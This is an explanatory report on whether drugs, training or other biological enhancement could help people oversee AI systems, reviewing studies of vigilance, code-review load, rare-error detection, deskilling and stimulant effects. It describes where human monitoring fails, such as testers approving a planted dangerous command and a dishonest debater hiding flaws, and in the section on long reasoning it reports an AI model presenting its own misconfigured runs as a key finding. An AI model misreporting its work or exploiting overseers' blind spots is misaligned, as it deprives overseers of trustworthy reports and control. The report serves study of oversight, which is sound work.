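# Could biological cognitive enhancement strengthen human oversight of AI?

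## What do human overseers of AI do, and what counts as biological enhancement?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do when they monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and step in if something is wrong. It happens both while developers train a system and after they release it. Biological cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental performance by acting on the brain or body, for instance with a drug, rather than by giving the person a better tool. AI systems now work faster than their overseers, produce more and outperform them in much expert work. Whether enhancement could help people keep up depends a good deal on what overseers do. For example, a drug that keeps someone alert at the end of a shift does not help a reviewer who is already alert but cannot follow the code.

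Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By this definition, an overseer could be a rater, a code reviewer, a monitor, or a manager who decides whether a product ships. The overseer is often also the user, as when a programmer gives an AI agent a task and has to approve its steps.

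### Four oversight jobs

The job closest to a security guard's is watching a stream of actions for rare failures. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands over many steps, create a lot of this work by asking permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered fifty or more requests.

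Those numbers are poor, but they need careful interpretation. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points and doesn't show that any individual got worse. The testers also had little at stake in an artificial environment, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check. Its figures from ordinary use likewise show users approving 97% of permission requests, though most of these are presumably harmless. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people who approve commands with little scrutiny can evidently still read critically when given something that encourages careful reading.

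This work mainly requires sustained attention, which psychologists also call vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, identifies the same difficulty for people who will audit suspicious behaviour by AI systems, since nearly everything they see will be fine. Monitoring also takes more than attention. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a signal detection task with three preconditions: the relevant cue has to reach the overseer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Enhancement might improve noticing, and perhaps interpretation, but it can't help when the interface doesn't display the cue.

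Approving an agent's steps also takes working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information while thinking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that a conscientious approver has to keep in mind the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions, as well as what might go wrong next. They argue that current interfaces do not help users keep track of all this, and that users who get repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely.

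Rating and reviewing outputs is slower work. Developers train many AI systems using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a system's answers and training pushes the system towards the kinds of answers they rated highly. At Mercor, a company that recruits experts to grade AI systems, a contractor might mark an AI-drafted financial memo or legal brief against a detailed rubric (Fortune, 2026). Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025.

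How hard the job is depends heavily on how much time the rater gets. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from real work tasks, experts ranked work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. (They were evaluating models, not training them, but the mental work is much the same.) In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants only 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The exercise was meant to gather ideas for better interfaces, not to measure accuracy, but with so little time, even quicker or sharper participants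 would probably have had to skip most of the checking.

Raters and reviewers rely on working memory, subject knowledge and judgment, the ability to reach sound conclusions on complex or uncertain matters and to know how confident to be in them. Code review uses all three. According to *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a study of the order in which reviewers see changed files, reviewers have to build a mental model of the program and reason about bugs whose causes are spread across it, which often exceeds their working memory. The study also lists confirmation bias and anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one saw first, among the causes of reviewers' mistakes. More working memory would not obviously correct either bias. It also would not remove all the disagreement among the *GDPval* experts, some of which may reflect legitimate differences about what makes work good.

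Fewer people decide whether to release or stop a system, and they do so less often. Gaube and colleagues give an illustrative case from a hospital that uses an AI tool to read scans. A radiologist notices wrong outputs and overrides them one at a time. A clinical safety officer looks at the pattern across many patients, a committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and finally the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. An AI company faces a comparable decision when it considers releasing a new model, with test results instead of patient reports. These decisions depend almost entirely on judgment rather than on watching for a rare signal. The decision-maker has to weigh incomplete evidence, compare the harm of stopping a sound system with the harm of running a faulty one, and avoid favoring an answer because it is convenient.

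The fourth job is research on how to make AI systems safe. It falls outside the definition that Gaube and colleagues use, since a researcher may never monitor a live system, but the other three jobs depend on the methods that researchers produce. One problem on the UK AISI agenda is how a person can judge the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do. One proposal is to have two copies of the system debate the answer, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. When researchers at OpenAI tried debates with human participants, they found that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language, or by building a long argument whose flaw was too hard to find. Theorists have since proposed a modified form, prover-estimator debate, intended to avoid the hidden-flaw problem under certain conditions, and the agenda calls for testing it with people. Progress on a question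 like this takes abstract reasoning, originality and technical knowledge over months or years, and depends very little on the sustained attention needed to review a long series of permission requests.

### What the law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, turns parts of these jobs into legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of over-reliance, the tendency to accept a system's output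 when it is wrong, which the law calls automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. EU lawmakers set these later dates in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

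Article 14 contains no measure of how well an overseer must perform. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general specify what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision point. Enhancement could close only part of the gap between what is required and what people can do. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. A drug or a training course might help with self-control and, less directly, with recognising risks, but it will not give a junior reviewer the authority to stop a product launch.

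### What counts as biological enhancement

The four main kinds of biological cognitive enhancement are drugs, training, brain stimulation and genetic methods. Drugs are the most familiar kind and include caffeine, methylphenidate (prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) and modafinil (prescribed for the sleep disorder narcolepsy). Training means repeated practice to strengthen an ability, such as daily exercises in holding longer and longer sequences in mind. Brain stimulation sends a weak electrical current or a magnetic pulse through the scalp to change the activity of the brain tissue underneath. Genetic methods include embryo selection, in which prospective parents use DNA tests to choose among embryos from fertility treatment, and gene editing, which alters the DNA itself. These methods take very different amounts of time to work. Caffeine acts within an hour, but a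 person born from an embryo chosen today could not work as a safety researcher for a couple of decades.

Some people would not call training biological, since it involves no substance, device or gene. It counts here because it changes the person's own abilities. Someone who learns to judge their own confidence more accurately keeps that skill when they change jobs. By this reasoning ordinary schooling would count too, and there is no sharp line between the two, but this section is concerned with programmes that aim to improve attention, memory or judgment in general rather than teach the facts of one trade. Checklists, better displays, a second reviewer and automatic filters like Anthropic's count as external help because they leave the overseer's own abilities unchanged, though they may well improve oversight more than anything that acts on the overseer.

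The definition also covers only healthy people, so methylphenidate for a person with an attention disorder is treatment. A healthy person who takes modafinil to get through a shift after being awake all night is harder to classify. The drug may bring that person back towards normal performance without raising a rested person above it, an effect called restoration. Restoration could be useful because oversight work includes night shifts and long sessions, but evidence for it is not evidence that the same drug makes a well-rested reviewer better.

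### How to read an effect size

Researchers use many different tests of attention and memory, so they convert each result into an effect size to compare them. The usual one is the standardised mean difference (SMD). It is the treated group's average score minus the untreated group's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose untreated people catch 70 signals out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and people who took a drug catch 72. The SMD is (72 − 70) / 10 = 0.2.

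If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.2 moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an SMD of 0.4 moves them to about the 66th. The scores of treated and untreated people still overlap heavily. With an SMD of 0.2, a randomly chosen treated person will score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With an SMD of 0.4, the figure is about 61%.

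A percentile is a person's rank among other people, not the share of errors they catch. In the example above, an SMD of 0.2 meant catching two more signals in a hundred. If the untreated scores had clustered more tightly, with a standard deviation of 4, the same SMD would have meant catching less than one more. An effect that sounds respectable in a psychology journal can therefore make very little difference to how many dangerous commands get through.

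Three more terms are common in this literature. In a placebo-controlled trial, some participants take an inert pill that looks like the drug, so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effect of expecting it to work. In a crossover trial, each participant takes both the drug and the placebo on different days, so researchers can compare each person's results under both conditions and need fewer participants. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, which makes the average published effect larger than the true effect.

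### A modest claim and a strong claim

The case for using enhancement to improve AI safety includes two claims that people often confuse. The modest claim is that enhancement would make today's overseers better at their current jobs. The tester would refuse more of the dangerous commands, and the rater would score the legal brief more accurately. The strong claim is that researchers far more intelligent than any now working could solve AI safety problems that present researchers cannot.

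Ordinary effect sizes are the right sort of evidence for the modest claim, and small effects could matter if errors in oversight accumulate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises one way they might. A rater's state may shift during a session, the shift may bias the scores in a consistent direction, and the bias may persist in the trained system. If so, keeping raters steady would improve the AI system as well as the ratings. This is still a hypothesis, and it would favour shorter sessions as much as stimulants.

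The strong claim depends on a much larger change in ability than an SMD of 0.2 or 0.4, and in a different ability. Its supporters mostly look to genetic methods, arguing that the hardest safety problems remain unsolved for lack of great intelligence. Drug trials provide little evidence for or against this, because participants spend a few hours on tests whose answers the experimenters already know, while the strong claim is about questions nobody has answered. The claim could be true even if stimulants helped no rested adults, and it would get almost no support from a pill that doubled the number of dangerous commands people catch.

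## Where do human overseers fall behind advanced AI?

The capability gap, the difference between what an AI system can do and what its overseers can check, has four parts. AI systems produce work faster than people can read it, and they know more than any single overseer across many specialist fields. Their errors can be so rare that people stop looking for them. Some of their reasoning is too long or too unfamiliar for a person to follow. Cognitive enhancement would help with these problems to very different degrees, and it would hardly help overseers keep up with the volume of AI work.

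### Speed and volume

The clearest measurements come from software companies, whose tools log every review. Developers submit their work as pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they are added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests using AI, and they did so ten months later. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers estimate that AI accounted for at least a 1.5-fold rise and at most the whole doubling.

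Human review did not keep up. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. It looks as though people could do only a fixed amount of careful reading and approved the rest with little scrutiny.

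Yet the code didn't visibly get worse. When a change breaks something, developers often undo it with another pull request, called a revert, and reverts did not rise as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but total pull requests per developer rose faster. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

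The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about whether reviewers still catch mistakes. Code is reverted only when somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The rate may have stayed flat because automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because human comments never prevented many reverts. If a coding agent hid a security weakness in the program, that would not affect the revert rate until someone found it.

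This company was unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited access to the tools, but review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. By June 2026, their human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure for other pull requests was 46%, so reviewers seem to be reading everything less closely, although some of the other pull requests probably contain AI code that the study could not detect. AI-written code is not quicker to check, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written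 pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

Even if a drug or a training course let reviewers work 10% faster with no loss of care, which would be a remarkable result, a reviewer whose workload had doubled would still face the equivalent of 1.8 times the old load. AI systems also keep getting faster. In OpenAI's simulations of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while taking roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. People do not speed up like that from one year to the next, so keeping up with the volume of work will require more reviewers or decisions about what they can safely leave unread.

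### Specialist knowledge

GPQA is a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), experts with PhDs answer about 65% of them correctly. The best version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. AI has made similar progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems.

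Human overseers are at a greater disadvantage than these scores suggest because AI systems cover so many fields. A physicist may well spot a bad answer about optics, but the same system also answers questions about enzymes and contract law, and no reviewer is an expert in every field it covers.

An overseer can check an answer without being able to produce it. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, and a programmer can run the code. The knowledge gap between overseer and AI matters most when there is no such simple check. For example, if an AI system recommends the worse of two treatments, the reviewer would have to know the clinical literature to see why the other was better.

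Enhancement could narrow the knowledge gap only slowly. Better memory or concentration might let someone learn a field faster, and the gains could add up over a career. But no enhancement supplies facts a person never studied. An organisation that needs someone to check answers about enzymes will do better to hire a biochemist than to enhance someone without that training.

### Rare errors

Sustained attention looks like the most natural target for a biological remedy, because the human weakness is so well documented. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch for occasional small signals over long sessions, and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth had already found that a telephone call,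 a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay special attention did nothing.

Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite a 15% drop in detection within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline usually appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it comes in the first 15. The largest pooled figure in Klein and Feltmate's review comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, who combined 138 experimental conditions and found an average loss of 0.71 in people's ability to tell signals from non-signals. That figure is not comparable with the SMDs described earlier, because See and colleagues divided the change by the leftover variation in the comparison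 over time rather than by the spread of scores between people. Dividing by the leftover variation tends to make an effect look bigger.

A person can miss a signal for two different reasons, and the difference matters a great deal for enhancement. Signal detection theory separates them. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart signals and non-signals appear to the observer, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal. If both kinds of event vary along a bell curve, then

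share of signals caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless events wrongly reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take an observer with d′ = 2.56 and c = 0, who catches 90% of signals and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless events. Now let c rise to 0.9. The observer can tell signals from non-signals exactly as well as before, but catches only 65% of them and raises a false alarm on 1.5% of the rest.

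Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether sensitivity or the criterion for reporting a signal changes during a long watch. Many early experiments with slow events found that people grew more reluctant to report a signal, while rapid events seemed to lower sensitivity as well. Klein and Feltmate add that an observer who daydreams for part of the session reports nothing during that time, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

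People also miss more signals when signals are rare, even in a short session. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between visual searches in which about half the images contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology, while their sensitivity did not detectably change. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so 1.80 may well be too high. In studies of this kind, people miss about 10% of targets when targets are common and 30–40% or more when they are rare. In one simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the frequency of targets from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common (described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Professional radiologists and security officers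 did not differ significantly from novices in Caruso and colleagues' analysis.

The stricter criterion makes sense for an overseer who only wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 requests from a coding agent and one of them is dangerous. In the example above, moving c from 0 to 0.9 avoids about 85 needless interruptions but lowers the chance of catching the dangerous request from 90% to 65%. This is a bad trade only because a missed disaster does so much more harm than a false alarm.

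Greater alertness would plausibly help an overseer who is drowsy or has stopped looking, and a stimulant is an obvious candidate. But it would not change the expectations of an overseer who is wide awake and has correctly learned that problems are rare. Changing those expectations works better, although little else does. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to reduce the effect, including filming the searchers and using an eye tracker to tell them which parts of the display they had not looked at.

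Planting extra targets did work in Becker and colleagues' own experiment. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in a tenth of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with a known target and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. In a follow-up experiment, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. This is a problem for AI oversight, because the errors that worry people most may be ones nobody has seen before.

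Feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right makes the shift in criterion larger, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

Most of these experiments use letters, shapes or X-ray images, whereas an overseer of AI agents reads text. Few studies have directly measured how often working reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. The closest is Anthropic's test with the planted dangerous command, which most testers approved. The time testers had spent on the task and the rarity of dangerous commands could both have contributed to this result, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

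### Long or unfamiliar reasoning

An overseer can be alert, know the subject and have plenty of time, and still fail to see that a conclusion does not follow. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the research group Epoch AI, which gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt this. To catch the mistake, a reader had to connect a surprising percentage with a setting chosen several steps earlier.

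A competent researcher can manage that in a pilot experiment, but it gets harder as the chain grows, and code reviewers are already turning to AI for help. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review of it. They might have understood the code without AI, but the figure does mean that many reviewers' understanding of AI-written code comes partly from another AI system, so it is less independent than it looks.

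Of the four parts, this one offers the best case in principle for enhancement. A person who could hold more of an argument in working memory might notice that step 40 contradicts step 3. But the benefit is probably smaller than this suggests. People have always coped with long arguments by writing things down and dividing the checking among colleagues, so extra capacity would help mainly where several considerations must be held in mind at once. The gain would also come only once, while AI systems can keep producing longer arguments.

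If an AI system solves a problem with concepts that no person has used before, the overseer has to learn those concepts, which takes more than holding more items in mind. A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof line by line even if nobody understands it, but no such checker exists for a business plan or a proposed safety method. Overseeing this kind of work may require the far more intelligent overseers of the strong claim, rather than just the better overseers of the modest claim.

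### Where people still do better

Epoch AI's tests suggest that people still have something to contribute. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*), and marked the results against the standard it would apply to an employee. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that this still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples to copy, Claude Fable 5.1 included far too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

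Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, this time newer ones. None met Epoch's standard for its own staff, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

These are a handful of tasks at one organisation, whose staff both set the standard and did the marking, and people who have worked somewhere for years have an advantage in knowing what their employer likes. The human lead is also shrinking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. People's remaining advantage is mostly in deciding what is important and sensing when a result is too odd to be true. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, likewise finds AI close to expert level overall but well behind people in parts of many tasks, and observes that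 the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Overseers therefore have fewer mistakes to find, but the ones left are harder to describe or put on a checklist.

If that is right, an enhancement that improved judgment would be worth more to an overseer than one that merely kept them awake.

### Losing the skill to check

So far, human overseers' abilities have stayed the same while AI systems have improved, and those abilities may also decline. The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay competent to oversee work by practising it, and that AI now does the work they would have practised on. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI system drafted. The article suggests that the lawyer at some point loses the feel for what a contract has left out, which comes only from having written hundreds of them. On this view, a better AI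 system weakens oversight because people hand more work to it and keep less command of the work themselves.

This argument is plausible, but the article includes no measurement of anyone losing a skill in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured such a loss in colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, some before the centres introduced an AI tool for finding adenomas and some after (The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*). The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

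The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, as HMP Global Learning Network reports, so its true size is quite uncertain. If the patients were similar in both periods, the doctors overlooked adenomas in about a fifth of the people in whom they would once have found them. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. A standard formula converts an odds ratio into an SMD by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π:

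ln(0.69) × √3/π ≈ −0.2

The loss is about as large as the benefit of the imaginary drug used earlier to explain effect sizes, though the conversion is rough and uses the spread between examinations, not between doctors. An overseer who took such a drug and also came to rely on AI in this way could end up roughly where they started.

The study was observational, so doctors weren't randomly assigned to use the tool. Clinics may have been busier in the later period, or the patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The lower detection rate also doesn't prove that the doctors had lost a skill. They may have kept their ability to search but got used to waiting for the AI tool to point something out. That habit might reverse faster than a loss of skill would.

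Either way, a drug seems unlikely to fix this, because the doctors had lacked practice at searching unaided. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without the AI system, just as pilots have to fly some of the time with the autopilot off. This would take working hours, and reviewers whose load has just doubled have few to spare.

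## How much do drugs improve attention and memory in rested, healthy adults?

On average, a single dose of methylphenidate modestly improves rested adults' sustained attention and their memory for what they have studied. Modafinil's average effect is smaller, caffeine mainly speeds up reactions, and the evidence that any of these drugs improves working memory is weak. The volunteers in these trials had slept normally, so any gains were improvements on their usual performance rather than recovery from sleep loss.

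### How the drugs act

Nerve cells communicate by releasing chemical messengers into the narrow gaps between them. Two of these messengers, dopamine and noradrenaline, affect how alert people are, how much effort seems worthwhile, and how well the prefrontal cortex (the region behind the forehead) keeps information available for a task. Proteins called transporters pump the messengers back into the cells that released them.

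Methylphenidate blocks the transporters that clear dopamine and noradrenaline from the gap between nerve cells, so both stay there longer. Amphetamine also makes cells release more of both. Modafinil weakly blocks the dopamine transporter. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody knows exactly how any of these three drugs would improve thinking.

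Caffeine works mainly by blocking the effects of adenosine, a substance that builds up in the brain while people are awake and makes them sleepy by attaching to receptors on nerve cells. Caffeine occupies the same receptors without activating them, which also indirectly strengthens dopamine signalling.

Stimulants may help people concentrate mostly by making them more awake and more willing to persist. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The two groups differed in regions linked to wakefulness and reward, but not significantly in the networks that direct attention. When the researchers gave methylphenidate to five healthy adults, the largest changes appeared in the same regions.

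*Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reports that a related stimulant strengthened a network the researchers associate with sustained attention. This seems to contradict Kay and colleagues, but the network overlaps with the one used to measure arousal, so the two studies may be describing much the same change under different names. If Kay and colleagues are right, stimulants should help overseers more with reviewing long runs of permission requests than with evaluating difficult arguments.

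### Why a dose might help one person and harm another

More dopamine and noradrenaline is not always better. People with too little are drowsy and distractible, and people with too much become agitated and think less flexibly. Many researchers therefore expect performance to follow an inverted U as the signal rises. A simple version is

performance = P − k(x − x*)²

where x is the strength of a person's signal, x* is the strength at which they perform best, P is their best performance, and k sets how steeply performance falls on either side. If a drug adds an amount δ to the signal, performance changes by

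gain = kδ[2(x* − x) − δ]

The drug helps people who start more than half a dose below their best level (x* − x > δ/2) and harms everyone else.

Suppose k is 0.1 and the drug adds 1 unit. Someone who starts 2 units below their best level gains 0.3, and someone 1 unit below gains 0.1. Someone already at their best level loses 0.1, and someone 1 unit above it loses 0.3. A trial with equal numbers of all four would show an average effect of zero, even though the drug changed everyone's performance.

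This pattern, in which the drug helps people who start low and does little for, or harms, people who start high, is called baseline dependence. The model also implies that the right dose differs between people. The person who starts 2 units below their best level would do best with a dose of 2, and a dose of 4 would leave them no better than before.

Experimenters usually know a volunteer's test score but not the strength of the signal, and a low scorer could be on either side of the peak. The inverted U implies that low scorers will benefit more from a drug only if most of them have too little signal rather than too much.

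Some experiments show the expected pattern. Mattay and colleagues (2000) gave ten people amphetamine and tested them on the n-back task, in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item shown a set number of steps earlier. The drug improved the scores of people with a low working memory capacity and worsened the scores of those with a high one. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) cites three more studies in which stimulants impaired people who performed especially well. Kay and colleagues' data on children also fit the pattern. Stimulants were associated with better test scores among children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and with better school grades among those who slept too little. Well-rested children without the disorder got no better grades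 or scores on stimulants, though they reacted about 100 milliseconds faster. The comparison among children is observational, and children are not a close match for professional reviewers.

A statistical artefact could produce the same pattern. Scores vary from day to day, so people who do unusually badly on the placebo day will probably do better on the drug day even if the drug does nothing. Suppose scores on the two days have a correlation of 0.7, the value that Roberts and colleagues assumed when a trial didn't report one. People who score one standard deviation below the mean on placebo will then, on average, score only 0.7 below it on the drug day, an apparent gain of 0.3. People who score one standard deviation above the mean on placebo will appear to lose 0.3. These false effects are larger than most of the average drug effects in this literature. To avoid them, researchers have to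 measure baseline ability in a separate session, before the drug and placebo days.

The genetic evidence is mixed too. If baseline dopamine matters, people with different versions of dopamine-related genes should respond differently to stimulants. Ilieva and colleagues cite studies that found such differences and a later one that did not. They wanted to test directly whether baseline ability changes the effect of stimulants, but too few studies reported the necessary data.

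Baseline dependence is therefore plausible, but the evidence is too limited to predict which overseers a drug would help. If it is real, trial averages probably overstate the benefit for expert reviewers, who are likely to score above average on these tests when rested. Kay and colleagues say that high performers on stimulants can mistakenly believe they have improved, so a reviewer's own impression is not a good guide to whether a drug is helping.

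### What 47 studies found

Roberts and colleagues combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of modafinil, methylphenidate or amphetamine with a placebo. From each study, they used the highest dose, the hardest level of each task and the testing time closest to the drug's peak level in the blood. These choices probably favour the drugs. The table gives their effect sizes (SMDs), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

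| Ability | Methylphenidate | Modafinil | Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Sustained attention | 0.42 (about 0.19 to 0.65) | −0.13 (−0.52 to 0.26) | 1.08 (−0.40 to 2.55) |
| Selective attention (picking out a target among distractions) | 0.03 (−0.36 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.15) | 0.98 (−1.15 to 3.11) |
| Memory updating (replacing old items in working memory with new ones) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.37) | 0.28 (0.02 to 0.54) | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |
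| Spatial working memory | −0.14 (−0.50 to 0.21) | 0.21 (−0.03 to 0.44) | −0.01 (−0.50 to 0.48) |
| Recall | 0.43 (0.20 to 0.65) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19) | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.11) |
| Inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response) | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.15 to 0.57) |

Methylphenidate has the best results. Its estimate of 0.42 for sustained attention stays between 0.30 and 0.50 whichever study is left out. But it comes from only five studies with fewer than 200 people in total, and they did not all measure the same thing. Dockree and colleagues counted correct responses in a monotonous task, which is fairly close to catching a rare failure. Batistela and colleagues measured reaction time, and Sripada and colleagues measured how much reaction times varied, but an overseer who responds faster or more steadily does not necessarily catch more failures.

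The interval for this result needs a correction. The accepted manuscript prints −0.36 to 0.42, which is the interval for selective attention and appears to be a copying error. It cannot be right, because the estimate would lie at the very top of its own interval, and an interval that includes zero contradicts the reported p-value of 0.0004. The manuscript also reports a Z score of 3.55, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The standard error must then be 0.42 / 3.55 ≈ 0.118, and the interval is

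0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.118, or about 0.19 to 0.65

Anyone who needs the exact figure should check the published version.

Methylphenidate had no clear effect on working memory. The estimate for memory updating is close to zero, and the one for spatial working memory is negative but comes from only two studies. Both intervals include a small benefit. The result matters for code reviewers, who often run out of working memory.

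Roberts and colleagues tested whether modafinil's overall effect of 0.12 was negligible, which they defined as smaller than 0.2. The test indicated that it was, but only barely (p = 0.05).

Modafinil's larger effect on memory updating (0.28) comes from five studies, and leaving out any one of several makes it statistically non-significant. Roberts and colleagues also found no good evidence that modafinil's effect differs between abilities (p = 0.25). With eight abilities to choose from, one will often stand out by chance, so the overall estimate of 0.12 is probably the better guide.

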